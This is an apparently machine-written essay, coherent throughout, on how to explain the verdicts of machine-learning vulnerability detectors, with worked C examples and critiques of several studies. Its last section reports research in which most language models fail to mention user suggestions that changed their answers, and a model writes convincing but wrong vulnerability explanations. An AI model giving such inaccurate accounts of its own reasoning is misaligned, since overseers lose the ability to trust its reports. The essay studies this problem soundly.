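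The gain in accuracy can be large. *Mutual information*, from the same textbook, reports that using 10 to 100 selected words instead of all 132,776 raised F1 on news articles by about 0.1 for one simple probabilistic classifier and by more than 0.2 for another. *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification* (Forman, 2003) compared twelve selection methods on 229 problems and called effective feature selection essential for efficient and accurate text classification.

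A high score is still weak evidence about any one document. In the textbook's collection of 801,948 news articles, the word "export" has a chi-squared value of 284 for the topic of poultry, far above the threshold of 10.83. But only 49 of the 27,701 articles that contain "export" (about 0.2%) are about poultry, and the word's information gain is 0.0001 bits.

### Why this function got this label

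Zou and colleagues argue that feature selection finds features that help separate the labels across all examples, but does not show why one example received its label, as an explainer must.

Suppose five of the 1,000 functions call `vfprintf` and all five are vulnerable. The chi-squared value of `vfprintf` is 20 and its information gain is 0.012 bits, so it ranks far below `strcpy` on both measures. A general list might leave it out because it is rare, but if a detector flags one of these five functions because of the call, `vfprintf` is the explanation for that alarm.

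The positive score for `strcpy` also averages two opposite effects. For the 900 functions without `strcpy`, uncertainty about the label falls from 0.722 to 0.624 bits. For the 100 functions that contain it, uncertainty rises to 0.971 bits, because a split of 60 to 40 is closer to even than the original 20 to 80.

Feature selection usually uses the dataset's labels to rank tokens and does not involve a classifier. Two detectors trained on the same data would therefore get the same ranking, even if one relied on `strcpy` and the other on `if`. An analyst can replace the labels with a detector's predictions so that the ranking describes that detector, but every input still gets the same ranking.

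### Ten flaws with five tokens each

Suppose a detector recognises ten kinds of flaw, all equally common, and relies on a different set of five tokens for each. A general list of five tokens, used for every input, can contain the complete set for only one kind of flaw, so it explains at most a tenth of the alarms.

| List | Length | Alarms fully explained |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | at most 10% |
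| General | 25 | at most 50% |
| General | 50 | 100% |
| Made for each input | 5 | 100% |

The general list of 50 covers every alarm, but 45 of its tokens have nothing to do with any given one.

Even 10% is optimistic for a general list of five tokens. If half of 1,000 functions are vulnerable and each token occurs only with its own flaw, all 50 tokens have the same chi-squared value of about 53, so the top five depend on how the program breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, the chance that all five tokens belong to the same flaw is about one in 200,000. If they don't, the list mixes tokens from several flaws and fully explains none. Flaws in real code probably share some tokens, which would help a little. If all ten flaws shared one token and each had four of its own, the general list would need 41 tokens instead of 50.

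Some flaws are also easier to recognise than others, and their tokens can crowd out those of the harder flaws. Forman (2004), in *A Pitfall and Solution in Multi-Class Feature Selection for Text Classification*, found this problem while sorting technical support documents at Hewlett-Packard. Chi-squared and information gain score each word separately, so they favour the many strong predictors of easy classes and neglect difficult classes. Forman showed the effect on computer science abstracts from 36 fields, with 50 training abstracts per field. The 75 words with the highest information gain were spread unevenly over the fields and included none of the best predictors for one field.

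Forman's remedy is to cycle through the classes, adding the best word for each to the list, which improved results substantially across 19 datasets. It would be harder to apply to a vulnerability detector, because all ten kinds of flaw have the same label, "vulnerable". One could cycle through the flaws only if the dataset also recorded which flaw each function contains.

An analyst could try to adapt the general list of 50 by keeping only the tokens that occur in the function at hand. In the counting example, this gives exactly the right five. It fails when a token can occur without affecting the verdict, as `strcpy` does in one of these two functions:

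```c
void copy_any(char *src) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, src);
}

void copy_checked(char *src) {
    char buf[16];
    if (strlen(src) < sizeof(buf))
        strcpy(buf, src);
}
```

`copy_any` overflows the buffer if the text has 16 or more characters, while `copy_checked` has a bounds check that skips the copy if the text is too long. Suppose a detector returns 0.9 for a function that contains `strcpy` without `strlen`, and 0.1 for any other function. The detector flags `copy_any`. Deleting `strcpy` lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, so its importance score is 0.8.

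In `copy_checked`, the output is 0.1 with or without `strcpy`, so the same call scores 0. The important token is `strlen`, because deleting it raises the output to 0.9. A general list ranks `strcpy` the same for both functions, and highlighting the listed tokens found in each function would mark `strcpy` in both.

### Data with a switch

Chen and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the first feature, the switch, determines which others matter. The switch takes values around 3 or around −3 with equal probability. When it has one sign, features 2 to 5 determine how likely each label is, and when it has the other, features 6 to 9 do so by a different formula. Each input therefore has five features that matter, the switch and one group of four. A single list of five features, used for every input, can be complete for at most half of the inputs, and a list that covers all of them needs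 nine.

Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on this data and compared L2X with five other explainers, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradient times input. Each explainer ranked the features separately for each of 10,000 inputs. They scored the explainers by the median rank of the five features that mattered, where the best possible score is 3. L2X scored better than all the others.

All six explainers choose features for each input, so the experiment does not directly test a fixed ranking for all inputs. But the way the data works limits how well such a ranking can do. If it achieves a median of 3 for one half of the inputs, it can do no better than 5 for the other half.

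The median also cannot show whether an explainer found the switch. If the four other features take ranks 1 to 4 and the switch ranks last, the median is still 3.

Choosing features for each input helps little when the same ones always matter. In another of Chen and colleagues' datasets, the label depends on the same four features for every input. All six explainers were close to optimal on that dataset, and a fixed list of those four features would have been just as good.

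### Interaction is a separate matter

Tokens interact when the effect of one depends on another, as with `strcpy` and `strlen`. Two features interact this way in Chen and colleagues' simplest dataset, where the label depends on whether they have the same sign. Neither feature predicts the label on its own, so a method that scores features one at a time misses both. But the same two features matter for every input, so a single list for all inputs can be correct if the method that produces it also scores pairs.

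*Information and Interaction Among Features* defines interaction for a whole dataset. Two features X and Y have a positive interaction if Y is more informative about the label C once X is known:

```
I(C ; Y | X)  >  I(C ; Y)
```

Suppose a function is vulnerable exactly when it contains `strcpy` without `strlen`, and the four combinations of having or lacking each token are equally common. Alone, knowing whether `strlen` occurs provides 0.31 bits of information about the label. If we already know whether `strcpy` occurs, it provides 0.5 bits, so the interaction is positive. A general method that scores pairs would find this pair.

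A general ranking still would not show which pair decided a particular verdict, because it lists the pairs in the same order for every function. Suppose the detector also flags every function that contains both `fgets` and `vfprintf`, and it flags one that contains these two names as well as `strcpy` and `strlen`. The presence of `strlen` rules out `strcpy` as the cause, so the alarm comes from `fgets` and `vfprintf`. Deleting either of these clears the alarm, while deleting both `strcpy` and `strlen` does not.

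Important tokens can also vary between inputs even when the tokens don't interact. A linear detector adds a fixed weight for each word it finds, so no word's effect on the score depends on another. Its explanations still differ between functions, because a call can contribute to the score only in functions where it occurs.

### What general lists reveal

The main argument for general lists is that an explanation of one input can reflect noise, such as the randomness in LIME's sampling. In Li and colleagues' example, only one of five selected tokens stayed the same after renaming, which shows how fragile the list for one input can be.

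Pooling many lists reduces this problem. If an explainer adds one irrelevant word to each of 1,000 lists, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100, each word appears by mistake only about ten times, while a word the detector regularly relies on might appear hundreds of times.

A single list also does not apply to other inputs, as `copy_any` and `copy_checked` show, so it cannot reveal which tokens the detector generally relies on. A semicolon in one explanation may be the explainer's error, but Warnecke and colleagues saw many semicolons, brackets and equality signs among VulDeePecker's highlighted tokens and took them as a sign that the detector overfits its training data.

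#### Key tokens for a label

One compromise is to make a list for each label. Rabin did this for Java method names, listing the key tokens for each name. A key token appears in at least half of the reduced programs for that name. He called these tokens label-specific and the others input-specific. For `equals`, a method that compares two objects, Code2Vec's key tokens were `boolean`, `Object`, `return`, `o` and `obj`. These match the usual form of the method, which takes an object and returns true or false.

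Most of the tokens did not generalise even this far. For the ten most common names, the programs Perses reduced contained 238 candidate tokens, counted separately for each name, and only 47 met the threshold. The other 80% were specific to particular inputs. Code2Seq had 16 candidates for `get`, but none appeared in half of the programs, so the list for that name was empty. Methods called `get` can return almost anything, which may be why they have so little in common.

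`void` was the only key token on Code2Seq's lists for both `setUp` and `init`, so this token alone cannot explain why the model predicted one name rather than the other. The key tokens affected the models' predictions, though less for Code2Vec than for Code2Seq. Renaming a variable on the Perses list changed Code2Vec's prediction in 18% of cases, compared with 11% for variables in general.

Label-specific lists would probably work less well for vulnerability detectors, because the label "vulnerable" covers many different flaws. In the example with ten flaws, each important token appears in only a tenth of the vulnerable functions, so none reaches Rabin's threshold of one half.

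#### Pooling thousands of explanations

Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, argue that explanations of single predictions cannot test general claims, such as the claim that a model consistently understands conditional logic. Their method, CodeQ, pools thousands of explanations of models that generate code. The researchers first fine-tune the model on inputs with randomly missing words, so that incomplete contexts are not out of distribution. Then, for each token the model generates, CodeQ starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the earlier token that most raises the probability of the generated one, until the chosen tokens are enough to preserve the prediction.

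CodeQ then assigns the chosen tokens to categories, such as loops, conditionals and punctuation, and combines the results. Khati and colleagues applied it to about 12,000 Python sequences generated by codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million parameters. They used entropy to measure how widely the explanations were spread over different tokens or categories. Grouping tokens into categories reduced the entropy by 46% to 52%, which they interpret as evidence that the categories extract a clear signal from noisy data.

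The reduction is weaker evidence than it seems, because merging items into groups never increases entropy, and even arbitrary categories would reduce it. Comparing CodeQ's categories with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the reduction comes from the categories' meaning.

Khati and colleagues also conclude that the model relies more on shallow syntax than on program logic. For prompts with a function signature and part of the body, punctuation tokens appeared in explanations about 36,600 times per trial on average, compared with 328 times for conditionals and 261 for loops. But punctuation is far more common in code than loops are, so some of this difference would appear even if the model relied on every token equally. Dividing each count by how often its category occurs in the prompts would make the counts more informative. The median strength of influence was higher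 for loops (0.092) than for punctuation (0.058).

The pooled results also depend on which inputs are pooled. The average influence of exception-handling tokens on punctuation was 0.647 when the prompt contained code and 0.196 when it contained only a description in words. A single average over all prompts would hide this difference.

CodeQ could be simpler to apply to a vulnerability detector, which outputs one label per function instead of a long sequence of tokens. But Khati and colleagues tested it only on code generation, with codeparrot-small and a 400-million-parameter model that writes Java tests. Both models are small by current standards. CodeQ also requires fine-tuning the model, which needs access to its weights, so it can't be used on models that companies offer only through an API.

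Both CodeQ and Rabin's lists start with explanations of individual predictions. An analyst can pool such explanations into a general list, but cannot recover them from that list. In the example with ten flaws, chi-squared scores would show only 50 tied tokens. Pooling the explanations would show that each of these tokens appears in a tenth of them. The individual lists would also show which five tokens appear together, so the analyst could recognise the ten kinds of flaw.

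### Specific to the input, stable under renaming

Some changes to the code should not change the list of chosen tokens. If a programmer renames `buf` to `dest` throughout `copy_any`, the function does the same as before, and a detector that relies on `strcpy` still flags it for the same reason, so the explanation should stay the same. Adding the bounds check changes what the function does and why the detector gives its verdict, so the explanation should change too.

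To measure stability under renaming, an analyst has to compare token positions instead of spellings. If `buf` is renamed to `dest`, an explanation that contained `buf` at a certain position should now contain `dest` at that position. Counting these as different tokens would make a stable explainer look unstable.

Some detectors remove the problem by replacing variable names with neutral ones before the explainer runs. If VulDeePecker numbers these names in order of appearance, a function and its renamed version become the same input. Any explainer without random steps then returns the same token positions for both.

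Other classifiers do use variable names, so a faithful explanation may have to change when a variable is renamed. Suppose a detector flags any function that contains either `strcpy` or a variable called `buf`. Either token is sufficient for the alarm on `copy_any`, and an explainer might return `buf`. After the renaming, the detector still flags the function, but only because of `strcpy`, so the explainer has to return `strcpy` instead. This variant would pass Li and colleagues' filter because the label stays the same. A stability below 1 can therefore result from the classifier's reliance on names as well as from faults in the explainer.

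High stability is informative only if the selections also differ between programs that the classifier treats differently. In the example with ten flaws, an ideal explainer has a Jaccard similarity of 1 between renamed versions of the same program and 0 between programs with different flaws. A selector that ignores its input scores 1 on both comparisons. Robin's stability of 0.93 on authorship comes from comparing programs with their own restyled variants, so interpreting it also requires the similarity between programs by different authors. If that similarity were also close to 1, Robin would be returning nearly the same features for every author.

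## What the selected tokens tell a reader

A security expert who sees `fgets`, `data` and `vfprintf` in the list for one function will think of a format-string flaw, but even a stable list does not show how the three tokens relate or how the detector combines them. Many readers also want to find and fix the flaw, and an explanation of the detector may not help them do that.

### From tokens to a rule

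Zou and colleagues tried to turn important tokens into rules that a person can accept or reject. They replace each important token with another of the same type, such as another function name, and see how the detector responds. They then fit a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts the detector's label. They combine the tree with the data and control dependencies between the tokens, which show where one statement uses a value from another or decides whether another runs. Finally, an expert writes the rule in words.

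Take the detector that flags code only if it contains both `fgets` and `vfprintf`, and suppose an explainer has also listed `data`. Three tokens, each either kept or replaced, give eight versions of the code. This tree fits all eight:

```
Is fgets still there?
  no  → not vulnerable
  yes → Is vfprintf still there?
          no  → not vulnerable
          yes → vulnerable
```

The selected tokens omit `data` because replacing it never changes the label. The dependencies include it, since `fgets` fills `data` and `vfprintf` uses it as a format. An expert might then write the rule "text that `fgets` reads reaches the format argument of `vfprintf`". This rule describes the flaw correctly but not the detector, whose output is the same wherever the text goes. The detector would also flag a repaired program that calls `fgets` and then `vfprintf(stdout, "%s", args)`. An analyst can test such a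 rule by writing pairs of programs that differ only in whether they satisfy it and checking whether the detector's label changes.

One of Zou and colleagues' rules concerns a call to `recv`, which reads data from a network connection, inside a `for` loop. An analyst can see why this might be dangerous, since an attacker may control the data and the loop can keep writing it past the end of a buffer. But many safe programs also receive data in a loop, so the rule gives a reason to look at the code rather than proof of a flaw.

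Another rule, that the code "ends with `);`", makes no sense as a statement about security, because almost every C statement that consists of a function call ends this way. The rule may still describe the detector's behavior accurately. A VulDeePecker gadget can end with the library call it leads up to, so the last two characters may only reflect how a program prepared the data. Omitting the rule from an explanation because it looks silly would hide a fault in the detector.

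Zou and colleagues also ran a user study in which eight students assessed 20 rules. The scores varied greatly depending on whether the detector's label was "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" and whether it was right. The scores for these four outcomes, from lowest to highest, were 0.46, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98. A reader's success with one outcome is therefore a poor guide to their success with the others.

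The study is small, and students may read rules differently from working analysts. It also cannot separate the quality of the tokens from the skill of the expert who wrote the rules. Readers can find a rule clear even when the detector does not follow it, as with the format-string rule above.

### How often the tokens fall on the flaw

Cheng and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps locate a flaw by comparing the selected tokens with the lines that contain it:

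```
coverage = selected tokens on the flawed lines / all tokens on the flawed lines
```

The result depends on which lines count as flawed. This is a shortened version of one of their examples:

```c
char *data = new char[50];
char dest[100];
memset(dest, 'C', 100-1);
dest[100-1] = '\0';
memmove(dest, data, strlen(dest)*sizeof(char));
```

The last line, the `memmove`, copies 99 characters out of an array that holds 50. It is the triggering line, where the flaw takes effect. The dataset's repair changes the first line to make `data` 100 characters long, so the first line is a fixing line. The `memmove` line is identical in the flawed and repaired programs, so it can't help a detector tell them apart. Cheng and colleagues therefore expected explanations to cover the fixing lines well.

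The table shows the best coverage of fixing lines that any of five explainers achieved with seven tokens. The ceiling is the coverage if all seven tokens were on fixing lines. It is below 1 because those lines often contain more than seven tokens.

| Detector | Dataset | Best explainer | Random tokens | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenLSTM | SARD | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| SySeVR | SARD | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
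| VulDeePecker | SARD | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| TokenLSTM | Fan | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| SySeVR | Fan | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| VulDeePecker | Fan | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

For TokenLSTM on SARD, the best explainer (SHAP) covered about twice as much as random choice but only about a quarter of what was possible. With one token, SHAP's coverage was 0.10 out of a possible 0.21, almost half of the maximum, while random choice reached a tenth of the maximum. At least in these test programs, a developer who looks at the top token first has a fair chance of finding a line that needs changing, but the next six tokens help much less.

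Coverage also had little relation to fidelity. DeepLift had the lowest fidelity of the five explainers for SySeVR on SARD, but the highest coverage. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations in vulnerability detection. That follows if the purpose is to locate flaws, but an accurate explanation of the detector should have high fidelity and low coverage whenever the detector relies on something other than the flaw.

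Coverage also penalises short explanations. The line `char *data = new char[50];` has ten tokens. If the detector's decision depends entirely on the `50`, a perfect explanation contains only that token and has a coverage of 0.1. Adding six tokens from the same line that don't affect the decision would raise coverage to 0.7. Comparing coverage with the ceiling and the random baseline is therefore safer than comparing it with 1.

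### Repairs that the detectors did not recognise

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a selected token on the flawed line is evidence that the detector has found the flaw. For each of six types of weakness in SARD, they took 100 vulnerable programs that the detectors had flagged and repaired them by hand in new ways. In the example above, a new repair could shrink `dest` to 50 characters or copy only 50 characters, instead of enlarging `data`. Every token they added already occurred in the dataset, so unfamiliar tokens cannot explain the results.

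The detectors still flagged most of the repaired programs. Accuracy on the hand-made repairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 for the seven detectors, with TokenLSTM at 0.11, VulDeePecker at 0.14 and SySeVR at 0.19. This was 55 to 87 percentage points lower than their accuracy on the repairs in the dataset.

If an explainer returns the `50` in the first line of the example, an analyst would probably infer that the detector compares the two array sizes. But the detector may only have learned that `new char[50]` often occurs in the flawed versions of these test programs. In that case, the detector would still raise the alarm after `dest` is shrunk, because the token is still there. The explanation would be faithful and point to the right line, but the analyst's inference would be wrong.

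In machine learning, an artefact is a feature of the data that correlates with the label but isn't the reason for it. Cheng and colleagues accidentally found one in DeepWuKong, a detector that reads graphs of code. A data preparation error had given the same variable different neutral names in the flawed and repaired versions of a program. DeepWuKong classified both versions correctly, but misclassified both when the researchers changed the order of the names by hand. An accurate explanation of the original verdicts might have been a name like `VAR1`, from which an analyst could learn a good deal about the training data but nothing about the program.

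Names also affect larger models, though often only slightly. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, tested 22 language models on more than 2,000 Java test programs, before and after renaming the variables, methods and classes. F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.69 for GPT-4o and from 0.87 to 0.84 for GPT-5, and stayed at 0.86 for o3-mini. An unchanged F1 doesn't rule out reliance on names, because some verdicts may have become right while others became wrong. To find out whether a name mattered to one verdict, an analyst has to rename it in that program.

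### One alignment score, two opposite rankings

Pintore and colleagues compared explanations of transformer detectors with the known flawed lines. They scale each line's total token score to the range from 0 to 1. With r(l) for the scaled score of line l, and g(l) equal to 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other, their measure is

```
alignment = Σ min( r(l), g(l) ) / Σ max( r(l), g(l) )
```

Alignment is 1 only if every flawed line scores 1 and every other line scores 0. Pintore and colleagues tested the detectors on BigVul, the dataset that Cheng and colleagues call Fan. LineVul, trained on the same dataset, had an F1 of 0.91, but its alignment was only 0.121 when the line scores came from first-layer attention, 0.099 from last-layer attention, 0.096 from integrated gradients and 0.085 from AttnLRP. Pintore and colleagues conclude that the detectors' correct alarms depend mostly on lines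 without vulnerabilities.

The measure supports less than this, because very different explanations can have the same alignment:

| Score of the flawed line | Scores of the other lines | Rank of the flawed line | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fourteen lines at 0.5 | first of 15 | 1 / (1 + 7) = 0.125 |
| 0.5 | three lines at 1 | last of 4 | 0.5 / (1 + 3) = 0.125 |

If the flawed line ranks first, a developer who starts with the top line finds the flaw at once. If it ranks last, the developer reads all the other lines first. An average near 0.12 could occur in either case. It shows that a large part of the total score lies on other lines, but background scores on many harmless lines are enough to cause that.

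The study also has no random baseline. An explanation that gives every line a score of 1 has an alignment of 0.125 in a function with eight lines and one flaw, and 0.067 in a function with 15 lines and one flaw. Without that explanation's score on the same functions, readers can't tell whether LineVul's figures are better than chance.

The average is also lower because the test counts a missed flaw as 0, whatever the explanation, and because 426 of the roughly 1,000 vulnerable functions exceed the detector's limit of 510 tokens. In some of those functions, the flaw may lie in the part that the detector never reads.

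Alignment also hardly changed with the quality of the detector. LineVul trained on Devign, another collection of C functions, had an F1 of 0.11 on the BigVul test functions. Its alignment ranged from 0.091 to 0.128, about the same as for the version with an F1 of 0.91. If the better detector made more use of the flawed lines, this did not show in the alignment scores. Reporting how often the flawed line ranks first, and how often a random line does, would answer a developer's question more directly.

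In one of Pintore and colleagues' examples, a call to `strcpy` on line 14 of a BigVul function can overflow a buffer. CodeBERT trained on Devign flags the function, but the first layer's attention is much higher on other lines, including a call to `memcpy` on line 18. Among the 10,018 vulnerable samples in Devign, `memcpy` occurs 766 times, while `strcpy` appears in only 36 samples. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities, which might explain the misplaced attention.

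This is plausible but incomplete, because a word helps a detector only if it is more common under one label than the other. If `memcpy` is just as common in Devign's non-vulnerable functions as in its vulnerable ones, it doesn't help the detector tell them apart. Previous research also found that only 24% of Devign's vulnerable labels were accurate, so a detector trained on them had little chance to learn what a vulnerable line looks like.

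### A poor explainer or a misled detector

In the `memcpy` example, CodeBERT may have relied on `memcpy`, an artefact in this case, or it may have relied on `strcpy` without the attention scores showing it. Low coverage and low alignment are ambiguous in the same way.

Masking the lines and running the detector again can often separate them. The analyst masks the highlighted line, then restores it and masks the flawed one:

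| Output falls without the highlighted line | Output falls without the flawed line | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The explainer is right, and the detector relies on something other than the flaw |
| No | Yes | The explainer missed the line that mattered |
| Yes | Yes | The detector uses both lines, and the list is incomplete |
| No | No | The lines can replace each other, or the evidence is elsewhere |

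In the last case, the next step is to mask both lines together, since either line alone may be enough to keep the alarm on. All four readings are also valid only if the holes left by masking do not themselves change the output.

Cheng and colleagues ran a version of this test on TokenLSTM. Masking all the fixing lines lowered the output by 0.53 on average, and masking the triggering lines lowered it by 0.14. TokenLSTM therefore depended on the fixing lines, but no explainer covered more than 23% of the tokens in those lines. Part of the low coverage must come from the explainers or from the fact that short explanations score lower on coverage.

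They also retrained the detector and kept the explainers the same. The new training data paired flawed and repaired functions with equal numbers of lines, so that the two versions differed mainly in the fixing lines. With seven tokens, SHAP's coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.34, and coverage by LIME, LRP and gradient times input rose by five or six points. DeepLift's fell slightly. Evidently, the explainers were not the only cause of low coverage, and the detector had learned from its original training data to use other features too.

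The fidelity of all five explainers fell at the same time, in LRP's case from 0.76 to 0.50. This is not necessarily the paradox that Cheng and colleagues take it to be. A detector that relies on one token loses confidence when that token is removed, but a detector that uses several tokens in the fixing lines may make the same prediction without some of them. Its explanations would then have better coverage and lower fidelity.

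Another of their measures is harder to interpret. They altered one to three randomly chosen tokens or graph nodes at a time and looked at the changes that flipped an alarm to "not vulnerable". Depending on the detector, between 43% and 90% of those changes touched neither a triggering nor a fixing line, so unrelated edits can clear an alarm. But most of a function lies outside these lines, so most random edits miss them anyway. If these lines held a tenth of the tokens, random edits of one, two and three tokens would miss them 90%, 81% and 73% of the time. A detector with only 43% of its flips outside these lines would then be responding to them far more than chance predicts.

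### Checks that are not in the code

Many flaws consist of something the programmer left out. The function `copy_any`, which copies text into a buffer with `strcpy`, is unsafe because it has no length check. An explainer can select only tokens that appear in the code, so it can't select the missing check. At best, it can select `strcpy`, the call that needed the check.

The explanation `strcpy` is ambiguous for this function, because a detector that flags every `strcpy` and one that flags `strcpy` only when `strlen` is absent would both produce it. Deleting tokens doesn't show which detector produced it, but adding a `strlen` length check does, because only the detector that flags every `strcpy` still flags the function.

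Cheng and colleagues give an example from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The flawed function contains the statement `len -= cut`, and the repair changes it to `len -= cut + 1`. The repaired statement keeps every token of the flawed one, so none of them is wrong in itself. A graph detector called Reveal flagged the function, but none of the five explainers they tried marked the line. Even if one had, a developer would still have had to work out that `+ 1` was missing.

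#### Attention heads that respond to safe code

Some detectors may work mainly by looking for protection, as *Dissecting the Black Box* concluded from attention heads that are more active on safe code. The study examined how Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, classified 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. It ranked attention heads by

```
I = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 · (H_safe − H_vulnerable)
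```

where m is the average of a head's highest attention weight and H is its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its attention. A negative value means that the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The five top-ranked heads had values between −0.41 and −0.49, and the paper suggests that they recognise patterns such as boundary checks.

If the model raises an alarm because such patterns are absent, the most important fact may be that a head stayed inactive. No token in the function caused this, so a list of tokens cannot show it. The paper instead proposes explanations in terms of the heads, for example that the head for safe syntax responded weakly, so the model found no familiar protection.

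The ablation results do not fit this account well. If safety heads keep the model from labelling functions vulnerable, disabling one should make it label more safe functions vulnerable. The study disabled only the fifth-ranked of the five heads and found the opposite. The model still correctly classified 95.1% of the safe functions it had originally classified correctly, but only 61.5% of the vulnerable ones. Replacing the activity of layer 11 with its average had a stronger effect in the same direction, leaving 64.9% of the safe functions and 6.0% of the vulnerable ones correctly classified.

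The model seems to raise an alarm only on positive evidence and to fall back on "safe" when a component is missing. The head may contribute to both verdicts. Its sharper focus on safe code could have a simpler cause, such as safe functions being shorter on average, which would spread attention over fewer tokens. Disabling the top-ranked head, or adding and removing a boundary check in otherwise identical functions, would test the claim more directly. The study covers only one small model, so the mechanism may differ in current large ones.

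The paper points out that if safety patterns can suppress an alarm, an attacker could suppress it by adding checks that protect nothing. The toy detector that looks for `strcpy` without `strlen` has this weakness, since an unrelated call to `strlen` would suppress its alarm. In `copy_checked`, the explanation `strlen` would look reassuring whether or not the call protected the buffer.

#### Scoring what a reviewer would have written

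A language model can suggest what should have been in the code. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, use this to find flaws in programs that work correctly but fail a security test. They give a finished program to a reviewing model twice, once with instructions to look for security flaws and once with instructions to improve readability and style. Each time, they measure how likely the model would be to reproduce every token of the program. The score of token t, which they call audit pressure, is

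```
pressure(t) = log P(t | style review) − log P(t | security review)
```

A high pressure score means that the model would keep the token in a style review but probably change it in a security review. In one example, a program passes a user's text to `eval`, which runs it as code. The model gave the token after `eval` a probability of 51% in the style review and less than 1% in the security review, so the score is at least log(0.51/0.01), or about 3.9. In the security review, the model gave a probability of 74% to a different continuation, the start of a safer way to parse the text.

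A missing check also affects the token scores. In `copy_any`, a security reviewer might want to write `if (strlen(src)` where the program has `strcpy`. This lowers the probability of `strcpy`, so the explanation highlights it as the first token after the missing check. An ordinary explanation would also highlight `strcpy`. The token the reviewer preferred helps the developer see what is missing, so a tool should display it next to the score.

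Rahman and colleagues tested audit pressure on 63,684 programs that 12 models had written for 899 tasks. It ranked the flawed statement first in 58% of insecure programs and in the top three in 85%, while a random ranking put it first in 9%. On a sample of the programs, a leading language model simply asked to find the flaw ranked it first in 70% of cases, compared with 54% for audit pressure.

These scores describe the reviewing model and the program. They do not explain why another detector raised an alarm, and that detector may have relied on an artefact even if the reviewer finds a real flaw in the same function. An analyst can use the reviewer to test the detector, however, by inserting the check that the reviewer would have added and running the detector again. If the detector's output falls, and an irrelevant insertion of similar length does not lower it, the absence of the check contributed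 to the alarm.

### Models' own accounts of their reasons

A large language model can also explain its verdict in words, such as "this function copies text without checking its length". This kind of explanation is easier to read than a list of tokens and can describe something missing from the code, but it may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately models report what influenced their answers. They asked factual questions and added a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X". Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on. To test whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers asked the question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer when it was included and gave that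 answer at most once in the four tries without it. If the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, the suggestion had not been needed.

This test works like the deletion tests for tokens, but it deletes a whole suggestion. A model can err by failing to mention a suggestion that changed its answer or by mentioning one that made no difference. The table gives results for five of the eleven leading models in the study, on 1,708 questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions a model mentioned and the share of other suggestions it left out. Random guessing gives 0.50.

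| Model | Mentioned influential suggestions | Mentioned suggestions without influence | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Nine of the eleven models mentioned an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini mentioned most of the influential suggestions, but it also credited most of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy.

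Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned open models on their own answers, changing only the last line to match the result of the deletion test. On the same questions, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.79. After training, it mentioned 68% of the suggestions that had changed its answer and 10% of the others.

It matters where the training applies. On a smaller set of questions, a version of Qwen3-8B that learned to acknowledge influence in its written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in that reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer, so developers who read only the final answer would not have benefited.

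The questions were about trivia and common misconceptions, not code. A suggestion is also a single block of text that is easy to remove, while a function contains hundreds of tokens that may act together. Reporting which tokens mattered is probably harder, but the error rates can't be used as estimates for vulnerability detection. Like occlusion, the deletion test can miss a token's importance when another token is enough to produce the same result, so it would mark down a model that correctly named two risky calls when either one would trigger the alarm.

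A model that is told code is vulnerable can write a convincing explanation even when the code has no flaw. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the findings of Semgrep, a tool that checks code against rules, and asked four experienced security trainers to rate the explanations. The trainers rated 90% of them good or very good for accuracy, but the researchers found that the text implied a vulnerability even where Semgrep had raised a false alarm. GPT-4o was explaining another tool's verdict, but a model that has just answered "vulnerable" may also write a convincing explanation of its own verdict when that verdict is wrong.

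Unlike a model's own account of its decision, a token list from a deletion method does not depend on the model's ability to describe itself, because it comes from observing how the output changes when the code changes. But the account can name relations and missing code, which the list cannot, so it is a good source of hypotheses to test.

Suppose a model flags `copy_any` and its explanation is that the length check is missing. An analyst can test this with two altered versions, one in which a `strlen` check protects the copy and one that calls `strlen` but never uses the result. If the explanation is right, the model should flag only the second version. If it flags neither, it is probably responding to the name `strlen`, and its explanation describes the flaw in the code more accurately than the reason for the model's decision.
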